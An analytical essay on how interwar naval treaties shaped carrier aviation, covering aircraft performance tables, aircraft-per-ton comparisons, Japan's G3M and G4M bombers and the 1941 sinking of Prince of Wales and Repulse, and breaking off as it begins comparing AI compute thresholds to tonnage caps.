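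The argument that there was no sound technical method for limiting aircraft looks much weaker. Unladen weight was easy to define and check, and a combined limit on numbers and weight would have restrained the largest bombers, though it would not have stopped aircraft from improving. The German limits needed revision after three years, and the press report of 1927 had already suggested that countries should commit themselves to an air agreement for only five years. A single review after eight years, as in the naval treaty, would have been far too slow for aircraft.

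*Difficulty of enforcement.* The Allies could inspect factories and airfields in Germany, but not the secret German flying school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. The British draft would have let its Permanent Disarmament Commission investigate any party's territory by a two-thirds vote, which might have made that kind of evasion riskier. No government tested such inspections on the great powers' armed forces, so the German case is weak evidence of how well they would have worked.

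The experts' best reason against limiting aircraft was the link with civil aviation, and it grew stronger. By 1932, according to the League of Nations documents, the heaviest civil aircraft could lift about 27,000 kilograms and the heaviest military one about 15,000. A limit on the size of military aircraft alone would not have covered the largest aircraft in the world. The objection still hardly applied to carrier aircraft, but none of the schemes at Geneva gave them a separate weight limit. The 1930 draft came closest, with an optional column in its tables where a state could enter the number and horsepower of the aeroplanes on its carriers.

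## How carrier aircraft improved under a fixed tonnage cap

No naval treaty limited the number or performance of the aircraft aboard a carrier, so the same tonnage gave a navy more air power over time. American carrier fighters reached about 120 miles per hour in 1922 and 330 in 1941. Over the same period, deck crews learned to operate at least twice as many aircraft from the same ship.

### The aircraft

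The table gives rounded figures for American carrier aircraft. It adds one Japanese torpedo plane because the US Navy's torpedo plane in 1941 was still the Douglas TBD of 1937. The ranges are roughly the farthest each aircraft could fly at an economical speed. A squadron had to find its target, attack and get home, so it could only strike targets well under half that distance away.

| Role | Aircraft | In service | Engine power | Top speed | Range | Load |
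|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Curtiss TS-1 | 1922 | 200 hp | 123 mph | 480 miles | None |
| Fighter | Boeing F4B-1 | 1929 | 450 hp | 176 mph | 370 miles | Light bombs |
| Fighter | Grumman F3F-1 | 1936 | 650 hp | 231 mph | 880 miles | 230 lb |
| Fighter | Grumman F4F-3 Wildcat | 1941 | 1,200 hp | 330 mph | 845 miles | 200 lb |
| Torpedo plane | Douglas DT-2 | 1922 | 450 hp | 100 mph | 290 miles | 1,800-lb torpedo |
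| Torpedo plane | Martin T4M-1 | 1928 | 525 hp | 114 mph | 360 miles | Similar torpedo |
| Torpedo plane | Douglas TBD-1 | 1937 | 900 hp | 206 mph | 435 miles | 1,900-lb torpedo |
| Torpedo plane | Nakajima B5N2 (Japan) | 1940 | 1,000 hp | 235 mph | 600 miles | 1,760-lb torpedo |
| Dive bomber | Martin BM-2 | 1932 | 625 hp | 146 mph | 410 miles | 1,000 lb |
| Dive bomber | Great Lakes BG-1 | 1934 | 750 hp | 188 mph | 550 miles | 1,000 lb |
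| Dive bomber | Douglas SBD-3 Dauntless | 1941 | 1,000 hp | 250 mph | 1,300 miles | 1,000 lb |

There is no dive bomber for 1922 because the US Navy took up dive bombing only later in the decade. A dive bomber releases its bomb near the bottom of a steep dive, which makes a moving ship much easier to hit than it is from level flight. In the 1921 trial against the moving *Iowa*, bombers in level flight hit the ship with only 2.5 per cent of their bombs.

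Torpedo planes gained speed and range but could carry hardly any more weight, since the DT-2 could already lift a full-sized torpedo. The British improved theirs less than the Americans and Japanese did. Their standard torpedo plane in 1941 was still the Fairey Swordfish, a fabric-covered biplane that could reach about 140 mph. A slow aircraft could still be dangerous to a ship at anchor, and Swordfish had crippled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto in November 1940.

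A rough calculation shows how much engine power, altitude and design each contributed to the rise in fighter speed from the TS-1's 123 mph to the Wildcat's 330 mph. The Wildcat was fastest at about 21,000 feet, where its engine still produced about 1,000 horsepower, five times the power of the TS-1. Top speed increases with the cube root of power, so five times the power would have made the TS-1 1.71 times as fast, or about 210 mph. Air at 21,000 feet is half as dense as at sea level, and the lower drag adds another 25 per cent, for about 263 mph. The rest of the gain came from a cleaner shape and a better propeller, which together had the same effect as halving the drag, although the Wildcat was more than three times as heavy as the TS-1.

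*Engines.* The US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, founded in 1921, encouraged manufacturers to develop more powerful engines and then invited them to design aircraft around them. It favoured air-cooled radial engines, which have their cylinders in a circle and need no radiator or coolant. The Pratt & Whitney Wasp of the mid-1920s produced over 400 horsepower and weighed about 650 pounds. The Liberty engine in the DT-2 was only slightly more powerful, but it weighed over 800 pounds without its radiator and water. Superchargers later let engines keep most of their power at high altitude.

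*Metal monoplanes.* A biplane's struts and wires hold its wings together but cause a lot of drag. Once designers could make a metal skin carry part of the load, a single wing was strong enough without external bracing, and it could be thick enough to hold fuel. Retractable wheels reduced drag further.

Variable-pitch propellers let pilots use a shallow blade angle for take-off and a steeper one for cruising, whereas fixed blades had a single angle for both. Blades at a shallow angle pull well at low speed, which an aircraft needs to take off from a short deck, but they waste power in fast flight.

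Carriers also limited their aircraft's performance. In 1937 American fleet commanders still wanted aircraft to land at no more than 65 mph with the engine cut. A slow landing requires a large wing for the aircraft's weight, which adds drag. Captain Sidney Kraus of the Bureau of Aeronautics argued that pilots should land under power, which would allow heavier and faster aircraft. But a fast, heavy aircraft was more likely to bounce over the safety barrier and hit the aircraft parked beyond it.

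### More aircraft on the same deck

That barrier was part of a new way of handling aircraft that began aboard *Langley*. The naval historian Norman Friedman describes the change in *Aircraft Carrier Evolution*, an article for Defense Media Network. American crews at first followed the British practice of taking each aircraft down to the hangar before the next one landed. Captain Joseph Reeves, who took command of the battle fleet's aircraft in 1925, had learned from war games at the Naval War College that aircraft were far more effective massed than a few at a time, so he wanted many more aboard *Langley*.

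Reeves saw that an aircraft did not need the whole deck to land. His crews developed a method in which a hook under the aircraft's tail caught one of the wires stretched across the rear of the deck. These wires, called the *arresting gear*, stopped the aircraft within a short distance. The crew unhooked it, lowered a wire barrier, and pushed the aircraft forward to the *deck park* near the bow. They raised the barrier again to protect the parked aircraft from any pilot who missed the wires. When every aircraft had landed, the crew pushed them all back to the stern, ready to take off again.

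The method let a carrier operate more aircraft because the deck held those that would not fit in the hangar, and because the ship could recover a large group before any of them ran out of fuel. Naval Gazing (2024), a blog on naval history, estimates that if aircraft returned with 20 minutes of fuel, an American carrier could land 41 of them and a British one only five. That is one landing every 30 seconds compared with one every five minutes.

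Wheel brakes helped with take-off. Naval Gazing (2025) explains that brakes let pilots hold their position without wooden chocks under the wheels. With brakes and a swivelling tailwheel, they could also park in a staggered pattern instead of a single line down the centre. This made room for more aircraft at the stern while leaving enough clear deck ahead for the first to take off.

Accounts differ on how much Reeves increased the number of aircraft on each carrier. *Sizing the Carriers* (Tangredi, 2021) reports that he doubled *Langley*'s aircraft from 24 to 48 and raised *Saratoga*'s from 74 to 90. Defense Media Network reports a fourfold increase for *Langley* and about 100 aircraft each for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. If *Langley* ended with 48 in both accounts, the fourfold increase implies that it started with 12. Twelve may be the number of aircraft the ship was operating when Reeves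 arrived, and 24 the number it could hold.

By 1929 Reeves was writing of the "vital importance" of taking as many aircraft to sea as the fleet's ships could carry (reprinted in MacDonald 1962, *Carrier Evolution VI*). In that year's fleet exercise, *Saratoga* made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* together made a similar attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932.

The British also had carriers to experiment with, but the Royal Air Force had controlled their naval aircraft since 1918. When the Royal Navy tested how many aircraft a carrier could operate, it deferred to the pilots, who did not want to risk landing behind a row of parked aircraft. Reeves's pilots were naval officers under his command, and they accepted the risk.

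### Aircraft per ton

The next table divides the number of aircraft by standard displacement. The counts are approximate because navies counted spare aircraft differently and larger types took up more room. The figure for *Hōshō* comes from the essay *The Ingenuity of Imperial Japanese Aircraft Carriers*.

| Carrier | Navy | Standard tons | Aircraft | Aircraft per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
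| *Langley*, before Reeves | United States | 12,700 | 24 | 1.9 |
| *Langley*, after Reeves | United States | 12,700 | 48 | 3.8 |
| *Saratoga* | United States | 33,000 | 90 | 2.7 |
| *Ranger* (1934) | United States | 14,500 | 76 | 5.2 |
| *Yorktown* (1937) | United States | 19,900 | 90 | 4.5 |
| *Eagle* (1924) | Britain | 22,600 | 21 | 0.9 |
| *Courageous* (1928) | Britain | 22,500 | 48 | 2.1 |
| *Ark Royal* (1938) | Britain | 22,000 | 60 | 2.7 |
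| *Illustrious* (1940) | Britain | 23,000 | 36 | 1.6 |
| *Hōshō* (1922) | Japan | 8,000 | 20 | 2.5 |
| *Ryūjō* (1933) | Japan | 10,600 | 48 | 4.5 |
| *Sōryū* (1937) | Japan | 15,900 | 57 | 3.6 |
| *Shōkaku* (1941) | Japan | 25,700 | 72 | 2.8 |

At *Langley*'s early ratio of aircraft per ton, the 135,000 tons of carriers that the treaty allowed the United States and Britain each would have held about 255 aircraft. At *Yorktown*'s ratio, the same tonnage would have held about 610, more than twice as many.

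According to Friedman in Defense Media Network, the British insisted on a large total carrier tonnage because they thought a fleet needed many aircraft and that no carrier could operate more than a few. The press reports of the December 1921 meeting do not mention this demand. If Friedman is right, the negotiators based the cap on an estimate of aircraft per ship that Reeves proved wrong within a few years. The United States and Japan then had enough tonnage for the powerful carrier forces with which they began the Pacific war.

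British ships carried fewer aircraft partly because their crews kept every plane in the hangar, and partly because *Illustrious* and its sister ships used much of their weight for armour around it. *Saratoga* also looks inefficient, but some of its weight went to 8-inch guns and the battlecruiser engines it had kept.

The cap made American officers think hard about the best size for a carrier. After *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, the Navy had 69,000 tons left. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics, proposed to divide this among five ships of 13,800 tons, because several small ships would have more total deck space than a few large ones. Only the first, *Ranger*, was built. Tangredi writes that it cost about half as much as *Lexington* or *Saratoga*, but it was slower and had no underwater protection, and at first it could not operate torpedo planes. As aircraft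 grew, it fell further behind, and the Navy kept it away from the Pacific during the war.

Contemporary design studies estimated that another 4,000 tons would let a carrier take 15 more aircraft. Tangredi treats this as evidence for larger ships, but it is weak evidence on its own, because the gain is only 3.8 aircraft per 1,000 tons, fewer than *Ranger* already had. The better argument was that a larger ship was faster, harder to sink and able to handle heavier aircraft. Moffett himself had come to accept this view by 1931.

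The Navy therefore made *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* much larger. Together with *Ranger* and the converted battlecruisers, they left about 14,700 tons of the allowance, so the Navy built the next carrier, *Wasp*, to that size. It converted *Langley* to a seaplane tender so that the ship no longer counted as a carrier. In November 1938, after the cap had expired, Rear Admiral Robert Ghormley still saw possible advantages in 10,000-ton carriers, although he accepted that large ones needed less tonnage and fewer crew for each aircraft. Navy Matters' *USS Wasp Small Carrier Experiment* (2018) quotes him and notes that the Navy used the 40,000 tons Congress had approved that year for two large ships, *Hornet* and *Essex*.

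### The striking power of 20,000 tons

One way to measure the change is to multiply the number of attacking aircraft by the weapons each could carry, for a fixed 20,000 tons of carrier. At *Langley*'s early rate, that tonnage would have held 38 aircraft in 1922. Suppose half of them were fighters and the other half DT-2s with torpedoes:

19 × 1,800 lb = 34,200 lb

*Yorktown* was almost exactly this size. It could hold about 90 aircraft, but in 1941 a ship like it had 72 in its regular squadrons: 18 fighters, 36 dive bombers and 18 torpedo planes.

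(36 × 1,000 lb) + (18 × 1,900 lb) = 70,200 lb

The weight of weapons in one attack roughly doubled, entirely because more aircraft fit aboard. The number of attacking aircraft rose from 19 to 54, while the average load fell from 1,800 pounds to 1,300 because most of the aircraft in 1941 were dive bombers.

Doubling is a low estimate. In 1922 no torpedo plane was yet flying from an American carrier, and if *Langley* really operated only 12 aircraft before Reeves, the increase was about fourfold. The estimate also leaves out distance. If each load is multiplied by the aircraft's range, the total grew roughly sixfold, from about 10 million pound-miles to 62 million. A treaty limit on the number of aircraft per ship would have prevented most of the growth in weight, but the aircraft could still have flown farther and faster every few years.

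### The treaties of 1930 and 1936

All five powers changed the rules for carriers in 1930, and three of them did so again in 1936, but both times they changed the rules for ships, not aircraft. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the tonnage cap to carriers of 10,000 tons or less. The new definition, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, covered any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The treaty also barred these small carriers from having guns larger than 6.1 inches.

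Japan had planned *Ryūjō* as a ship of about 8,000 tons, which would have been outside the cap. Once the ship counted toward the cap, Japan wanted it to carry more aircraft for its tonnage and added a second hangar on top of the first. This doubled the planned number of aircraft to 48 but made the ship top-heavy, and the navy had to rebuild it soon after it entered service.

The 1930 treaty also barred navies from adding landing decks to their existing battleships. It exempted a support vessel from the tonnage limits only if the vessel met several conditions, including that it could operate no more than three aircraft at sea. The negotiators were therefore willing to count aircraft to classify ships, but they set no limit on the number or quality of aircraft a carrier could have.

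The treaty created a new loophole by letting navies fit landing decks on up to a quarter of their cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers. The American cruiser limit was 323,500 tons, and a quarter of that was enough for eight 10,000-ton ships. Moffett wanted eight *flying-deck cruisers*, with guns forward and a flight deck behind. The secretary of the navy asked Congress for $20 million to build an experimental one, but Congress refused, and the Navy never built any.

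Japan walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936, after the other powers refused it equal tonnage. The Los Angeles Times responded, "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In March, Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty, which reduced the maximum size of a carrier from 27,000 tons to 23,000 and the maximum gun caliber from 8 inches to 6.1. It did not cap total tonnage, so when the Washington limits expired at the end of the year, navies could build as many carriers as they liked.

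According to the American design studies, a carrier 4,000 tons smaller would carry about 15 fewer aircraft. Reeves had added at least 24 aircraft to *Langley* without making the ship larger. The new treaty did not limit aircraft either, and the US Navy's combat fleet grew from 972 aircraft in 1937 to 1,774 in 1941.

### Whether the limits sped up naval aviation

Several historians argue that the treaties helped naval aviation by restricting battleships. The evidence is strongest for the carriers themselves. Tangredi calls the 135,000-ton limit a "godsend" for American naval aviators, because Congress had shown no interest in building so many carriers. The Navy could argue that it needed the full amount to keep up with Britain and Japan. The treaty also let the Navy complete the hulls of *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as carriers.

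But Congress was slow to accept the argument. When *Ranger* entered service in 1934, twelve years after the United States signed the treaty, the country had used only about 93,000 tons of its allowance, or 69 per cent. The cap had been too high to matter in the 1920s, but later in the 1930s the Navy wanted more carriers than the treaty allowed, and Friedman considers the limits the main constraint on American carrier building by then.

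The historian John Kuehn gives a different reason for thinking that the treaty encouraged innovation. In *Agents of Innovation* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009), an interview about his book of the same name, he emphasises Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the Pacific. To fight Japan, the US Navy would therefore need a fleet that could cross the ocean without prepared bases. Kuehn argues that this pushed the Navy towards floating dry docks and new kinds of ship, including the flying-deck cruiser. In a review also titled *Agents of Innovation*, Pearlman (2010) thinks Kuehn proves that the treaty left the Navy stronger by 1941.

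Kuehn's account of how naval officers planned is convincing. It is harder to show that the treaty caused the shortage of bases, since Congress was unwilling to build the Navy up even to treaty strength and would probably not have paid for more bases anyway. The flying-deck cruiser is also an awkward example, because it was never built.

The Dauntless dive bomber is a better example of limits encouraging invention. The Navy had made *Ranger* small to get more ships from the tonnage it had left under the cap, and the ship was too small for the torpedo planes of the day. To give it some striking power, the Bureau of Aeronautics asked manufacturers in 1934 for a new dive bomber, and Northrop's winning design led to the Dauntless.

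The most serious problem for the idea that treaties drove the change is that Britain had the same carrier allowance as the United States and began with more ships and more experience, yet the Americans were well ahead by 1939. Irwin (2000) summarizes the explanation given in *American and British Aircraft Carrier Development, 1919-1941*, by Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles. Britain had put its naval aircraft under an air force that cared mainly about long-range bombing. The US Navy kept its aircraft, despite some 17 bills in Congress to merge military aviation, and had its own aviation bureau under Moffett. It also had the war games at the Naval War College, which Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, considers a major and perhaps decisive influence.

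The comparison is imperfect because the same cap affected the two countries differently. Britain's total already included several old carriers that the Admiralty knew were obsolete, and the cap stopped Britain from keeping these and adding modern ones. The treaty allowed Britain to replace them at any time, but the Admiralty doubted that the government would pay. Even so, tonnage does not explain why British crews put fewer aircraft on each ship or why their aircraft were slower.

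Fifteen years of treaty limits did not persuade navies that carriers should replace battleships, either. As soon as the limits expired, Britain, Japan and the United States all began building large new battleships. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles defend the American decision as sensible, since Japan was building battleships too and nobody could yet be sure whether battleships or carriers would matter more. Irwin cites other historians who blame a conservative navy still preparing for another battle like Jutland.

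Carrier aircraft improved mostly for reasons unrelated to the naval treaties. Airlines and armies also wanted powerful engines and metal monoplanes, and naval designers benefited from the same research. A carrier fighter of 1941 would probably not have been much slower if the conference had never met.

In a 1973 essay on nuclear arms control, the Oxford political scientist Hedley Bull argued that the naval treaties' limits on big-gun warships had unexpectedly stimulated work on other weapons, especially carriers and submarines. He warned that something similar could happen if the United States and the Soviet Union limited only their intercontinental nuclear weapons. The historian Ernest May summarises Bull's argument in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. Costlow, a defence analyst, similarly argues that arms control usually moves competition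 into areas that an agreement doesn't restrict.

Carriers fit Bull's argument only partly, because the treaty limited them too. A navy that could not build battleships could turn to carriers, but only until it reached its carrier allowance. Submarines fit better, at least until the 1930 treaty capped their tonnage for the three largest navies. The argument should apply most strongly to shore-based aircraft, since they could attack ships without using any of a navy's tonnage.

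## Land-based naval aircraft outside the tonnage cap

Japan did the most to build up *land-based naval aviation*, meaning aircraft that fly from shore bases to find or attack ships. On 10 December 1941 its bombers sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*.

### The Japanese programme of 1930

The London treaty of 1930 was unpopular in the Japanese navy. As the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* explains, the government accepted limits of 60 per cent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers and about 70 per cent in auxiliary ships as a whole. Katō Hiroharu, the chief of the naval general staff, tried to appeal to the Emperor to block the treaty. The navy later claimed that signing it had violated the Emperor's right of supreme command.

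In November 1930, seven months after the signing, the cabinet approved the navy's First Supplementary Programme. The navy would build up to the treaty limits in every class of ship and fund weapons that the treaties did not cover. The programme gave 247 million yen over six years to 39 warships and 45 million yen over three years to aviation, which was to grow to 14 air groups. Aviation received about 15 per cent of the total, or about 27 per cent of spending in the first three years if the navy spent each sum evenly. Some of the aviation money went to seaplanes and carrier aircraft, but land-based bombers were among the main projects.

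Japan was also running out of carrier tonnage sooner than the United States. It rated *Akagi* and *Kaga* at 26,900 tons each. Together with *Hōshō* and *Ryūjō*, they took up about 70,000 of Japan's 81,000 tons by 1933, which left room for one more small carrier.

### The G3M and the G4M

Rear Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, led the navy's aircraft development in the early 1930s. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, reports that from 1932 he wanted a land-based bomber that could fly more than 2,000 nautical miles and carry two tons of bombs. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, he persuaded the naval staff in 1933 to develop a long-range aircraft of this kind to supplement the carriers.

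History of War's *Mitsubishi G3M Type 96 Attack Bomber 'Nell'* describes the plan as defensive, with bombers flying from Japan's Pacific islands to attack a hostile fleet on its way to Japan. The islands included the Marianas, Carolines and Marshalls, former German colonies between Hawaii and the Philippines. Bombers with enough range could fly from several islands to attack the same fleet, so the navy would not need a carrier near each island. Japan held these islands under a League of Nations mandate that barred military bases, but bombers could later use runways built for civil flights.

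The navy's arsenal at Hiro built the first such bomber, which flew in early 1933. It had the range but was slow and cumbersome, and the arsenal built only eight. Mitsubishi then produced a single experimental aircraft with retractable wheels. History of War's *Mitsubishi G1M1* gives its range as 3,265 nautical miles, more than any other military aircraft of the time. Mitsubishi developed it into the twin-engined G3M, which the navy adopted in 1936, and followed that with the G4M, which entered service in 1941.

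The Admiralty's *Loss of H.M. Ships Prince of Wales and Repulse* (1955), a British staff history, gives the G3M a range of 2,125 miles and a bomb load of 1,100 pounds, and the G4M 3,075 miles and 2,200 pounds. The G3M's load must be too low as a maximum, because some of these aircraft attacked in December 1941 with torpedoes weighing about 1,760 pounds. Even so, neither bomber could carry the two tons Yamamoto had wanted. Their advantage was range, since Japan's best carrier torpedo plane carried a torpedo of the same weight but had a range of only about 600 miles.

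Mitsubishi achieved the G4M's range partly by leaving out armour and fuel tank protection. AirVectors calls the aircraft extremely vulnerable to fighters.

Foreign governments knew little about these aircraft. In April 1934 a member of Parliament asked about press reports that Japan intended to double its air force in three years, and Anthony Eden replied for the government that he had no official confirmation (Hansard, 1934). Pyke (2017) argues that American observers had followed Japanese aviation accurately in the 1920s, when Japan was fairly open and relied on Western help. After the war with China began in 1937, Japanese secrecy meant they knew almost nothing about Japan's aircraft, tactics and airmen, though they still judged the industrial limits of its air power correctly.

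### The sinking of *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*

Admiral Sir Tom Phillips left Singapore on the evening of 8 December 1941 with the two capital ships and four destroyers to attack the Japanese landings in Siam and northern Malaya. He had no carrier because *Indomitable*, which should have joined him, had run aground off Jamaica. The Royal Air Force had lost the airfield at Kota Bharu, so it could not give him fighter cover near the landings. Japanese seaplanes sighted his ships on the evening of 9 December and he turned back, but around midnight he headed towards Kuantan, farther south, because of a false report of another landing.

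Kuantan was 400 miles from the Japanese airfields around Saigon, and Phillips thought the risk justifiable. The Admiralty history attributes such a judgement to earlier war experience, in which torpedo aircraft had not attacked at long range and dive bombers had stayed within 200 miles of their airfields. High-level bombing was unlikely to do vital damage to a modern battleship. Intelligence reports had rated Japanese airmen poorly for years. Phillips did receive one good warning, on 9 December, when his chief of staff radioed that bombers in southern Indo-China could attack him five hours after sighting his ships.

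Those airfields had 99 naval bombers, in three groups that specialised in attacking ships. Captain Kameo Sonokawa, who commanded one of the groups, said under interrogation that every pilot had trained with live torpedoes (US Strategic Bombing Survey, *Operations of 22nd Air Flotilla in Malaya*, 1945). The navy's ordnance department had claimed that a torpedo would work when dropped from 500 metres, but the airmen found that only one in ten ran properly from 200 metres and half from 100, so they tried to drop from 20 to 50 metres.

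The Japanese had trouble finding the ships. A submarine reported them on the afternoon of 9 December, while ground crews were loading bombs for a raid on Singapore. The crews switched to torpedoes, but the aircraft searched in darkness and bad weather and found nothing. A second submarine sighted the ships early the next morning. The bombers took off at about seven o'clock without an exact position, flew south until they could see Singapore, and had turned back by the time a search plane located the ships. Aircraft with a shorter range would probably have had to return to base before then.

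The attack began soon after 11:00. Eight bombers hit *Repulse* with one bomb, which started a fire but left the engines undamaged. At 11:44 a torpedo struck *Prince of Wales* near the stern. In *Death of a Battleship*, Garzke, Dulin and Denlay (2012) use the wreck and survivors' testimony to reconstruct what followed. The explosion damaged the supports of one propeller shaft. The shaft kept turning off-centre and tore open the seals where it passed through the bulkheads. Water spread through several compartments, the ship listed by 11.5 degrees, and most of its largest anti-aircraft guns stopped working.

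*Repulse* dodged as many as 19 torpedoes. Captain William Tennant held a steady course until the aircraft had committed to their attack, then turned the ship parallel to the torpedoes' tracks. At about 12:20 he was doing this again when another formation, apparently heading for *Prince of Wales*, turned and attacked *Repulse* from the opposite side. He could not avoid both sets of torpedoes. More hits followed within minutes, and *Repulse* sank at 12:33. *Prince of Wales* took three more torpedoes and a bomb and capsized at 13:20, just as the first British fighters arrived.

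The British and Japanese counts of hits differ a good deal. The wartime British figures in the table come from a dispatch in The Gazette, the British government's official journal. The launches, the Japanese claims and the results of a 2007 diving survey come from Denlay's *Expedition 'Job 74'*. The number of deaths is the Admiralty's figure for crew minus its figure for survivors.

| | *Prince of Wales* | *Repulse* |
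|---|---|---|
| Torpedoes launched | 14 | 35 |
| Torpedo hits claimed by Japanese aircrews | 7 | 13 |
| Torpedo hits in the British dispatch | 4, possibly 5 | 5 |
| Torpedo holes found in 2007 | 4 | 2 |
| Bomb hits | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths | 327 | 513 |

The survey gives a more certain count of torpedo hits for *Prince of Wales* than for *Repulse*. Sand covers the part of *Repulse*'s hull where survivors reported two of the hits. The hull was visible at another reported point, but the divers found no hole there. If there are two more holes under the sand, eight of the 49 torpedoes hit, or about one in six. Denlay also gives a lower death toll for *Repulse*, 436.

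The Admiralty counts 84 attacking aircraft, 34 with bombs and 50 with torpedoes. Garzke and colleagues count 85 (59 G3Ms and 26 G4Ms), and Sonokawa remembered 88. The British thought they had shot down about eight. The Admiralty history, which had access to Japanese records, puts the loss at three aircraft and 21 men, which matches three crews of seven. Sonokawa said four aircraft were lost. By any of these counts, the Japanese lost far fewer aircraft than the half they had expected to lose.

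Japan would have needed about two more carriers to send 84 attack aircraft to sea. *Sōryū* displaced 15,900 tons and held 57 aircraft. If three-quarters of them were attack aircraft, as in a *Yorktown* air group, each ship could carry 43. Two such ships would have used almost 32,000 tons, about two-fifths of Japan's old treaty allowance, while the bombers at Saigon would not have counted against it.

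### The American dispute over coastal defence

The United States had the industry to build a similar force, but its Army and Navy could not agree on which of them should attack ships from the shore (Tate, "At War with the Navy"). Army leaders had concluded after the First World War that aircraft should support the infantry, but coastal defence gave Army airmen a mission of their own and a reason to buy long-range bombers. The Navy considered patrols over the sea its responsibility, even when the aircraft flew from land.

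In January 1931 General Douglas MacArthur and Admiral William Pratt, the heads of the Army and Navy, agreed that the Army Air Corps would provide the land-based aircraft for coastal defence. In August the Air Corps tried to show that it could do the job. With reporters watching from other aircraft, nine bombers set out to sink an old cargo ship, the *Mount Shasta*, 60 nautical miles off North Carolina, but failed to find it in bad weather. Three days later the bombers found the ship but could not sink it, and Coast Guard vessels finished it off with small guns. The Navy repudiated the agreement in 1933, after Pratt had retired.

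The Navy expanded its shore stations and added patrol planes. The Consolidated PBY flying boat, which entered service in 1936, could fly over 2,000 miles and carry bombs or torpedoes, though it was slow and the Navy used it mainly for scouting. The Air Corps received its first four-engined B-17 bombers in March 1937. In an exercise off California that August, navy patrol planes were to find the target ship *Utah* and army bombers were to attack it. The Navy reported the wrong position for the ship, so the bombers searched the wrong area on the first day. On the second day, they found the ship 285 nautical miles offshore, minutes before the exercise ended, and dropped water-filled bombs on it.

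On 12 May 1938, three B-17s intercepted the Italian liner *Rex* 620 nautical miles east of New York. Lieutenant Curtis LeMay navigated through rain and low cloud, and a radio crew aboard was ready to broadcast the interception. Finding the *Rex* was easier than finding Phillips, because the Italian Line had supplied her positions and a liner kept to a known route at a steady speed. The bombers also did not have to hit anything. The publicity briefly set back the Air Corps, but within a year President Franklin Roosevelt and General George Marshall, the Army's future chief of staff, were supporting long-range air power.

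By 1941 the United States therefore had aircraft that could fly as far as the Japanese bombers, but no comparable force trained to sink ships with them. B-17 crews practised bombing from high altitude, and the Navy's patrol crews mostly practised searching.

### Whether Japan would have built the bombers without the treaties

The timing of the 1930 programme and its emphasis on weapons outside the limits suggest that the London treaty had some effect. Cho (2017), in *International Relations, New Technology, and Adaptation of the Military Innovation*, treats Japanese naval aviation before 1937 partly as a response to the two treaties. But he also gives weight to new aircraft technology and to the lessons the navy learned in the war with China. Sonokawa's air fleet bombed Chungking in the summer of 1941, a few months before it attacked Phillips.

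The strongest reason to doubt that the treaties were necessary for Japan to develop land-based bombers is that its navy kept developing them after the limits expired. The navy issued its requirement for the G4M bomber in 1937, even though it was by then free to build more carriers and did so.

Japan's strategic problem would have been at least as bad without a treaty. American industry could build many more ships than Japan's, and the tonnage limits held back both navies. If the United States had used its full capacity, Japan would have had even more reason to look for a cheap way to weaken an approaching fleet. *Naval Air Operation*, a paper published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites the historian Geoffrey Till's similar view that strategic circumstances largely explain why Britain fell behind Japan and the United States in naval air power.

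The US Army had no carrier tonnage limit to work around, but it still bought a long-range land bomber, the B-17, because the technology was available and its airmen wanted an independent role. Japan would probably have built something like the G3M even without the treaties. The treaties more plausibly explain why the Japanese navy funded such an aircraft so early, and why it wanted one that could attack ships.

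### The carrier battles of 1942

Shore-based bombers could attack only targets within range of their airfields. Hawaii was more than 2,000 miles from the nearest Japanese airfields, in the Marshalls. Even a G4M could not have flown there and back, so Japan sent six carriers to Pearl Harbor. The success off Malaya depended on airfields in French Indo-China. Yamamoto could not have counted on those bases in 1933, because Japanese troops entered the colony only in September 1940, after Germany defeated France.

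The bombers could also fly farther than most fighters could escort them. Neither side had fighters over the ships off Kuantan until the battle was over. On 20 February 1942, 17 unescorted G4Ms from Rabaul, in the southwest Pacific, attacked the American carrier *Lexington*. Fifteen were lost, most to the carrier's fighters, and *Lexington* was unharmed. Garzke and colleagues doubt that a single carrier would have saved Phillips's ships. The *Lexington* action suggests one might have helped more than they think, though *Lexington* faced far fewer bombers than the 84 off Kuantan.

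Crews and luck mattered too. On 7 May, during the Battle of the Coral Sea, Japanese land-based bombers attacked Allied cruisers and destroyers that had no fighter cover, but hit none of them. Garzke and colleagues stress that the groups at Saigon specialized in sinking ships, and that ordinary land-based bombers had limited success against ships at sea for much of the war. Allied air forces did better later, using rockets, torpedoes, and bombs that skipped across the water.

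The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is the clearest comparison between land-based and carrier aircraft. Army, Navy and Marine aircraft from the island attacked the Japanese carriers on the morning of 4 June and hit none of them, but dive bombers from the American carriers sank all four. The island's aircraft were a mixture of types that had trained little together, and many of their crews were new, so flying from land does not fully explain their failure. But carriers could bring fighters and dive bombers to a battle far from other airfields, and the Americans could position their carriers where the Japanese did not expect them.

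Airfields remained valuable wherever the fighting stayed within range of their aircraft. From August 1942 the two sides fought for six months over Guadalcanal, largely because of its airfield. On 13 November aircraft flying from that airfield helped sink the Japanese battleship *Hiei*, which American warships had crippled the night before.

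## AI rules that count hardware, and how fast software improves

Several AI rules in force in December 2026 count computing power, much as the naval treaties counted tonnage. The European Union, California and New York use it to decide which developers have extra duties, and the United States uses it to decide which chips companies may sell to China. Most of these rules do not limit computing power itself. Only an international ceiling on the computing power used for training would work like the cap on carriers, and no government has adopted one.

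### Thresholds that trigger duties

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

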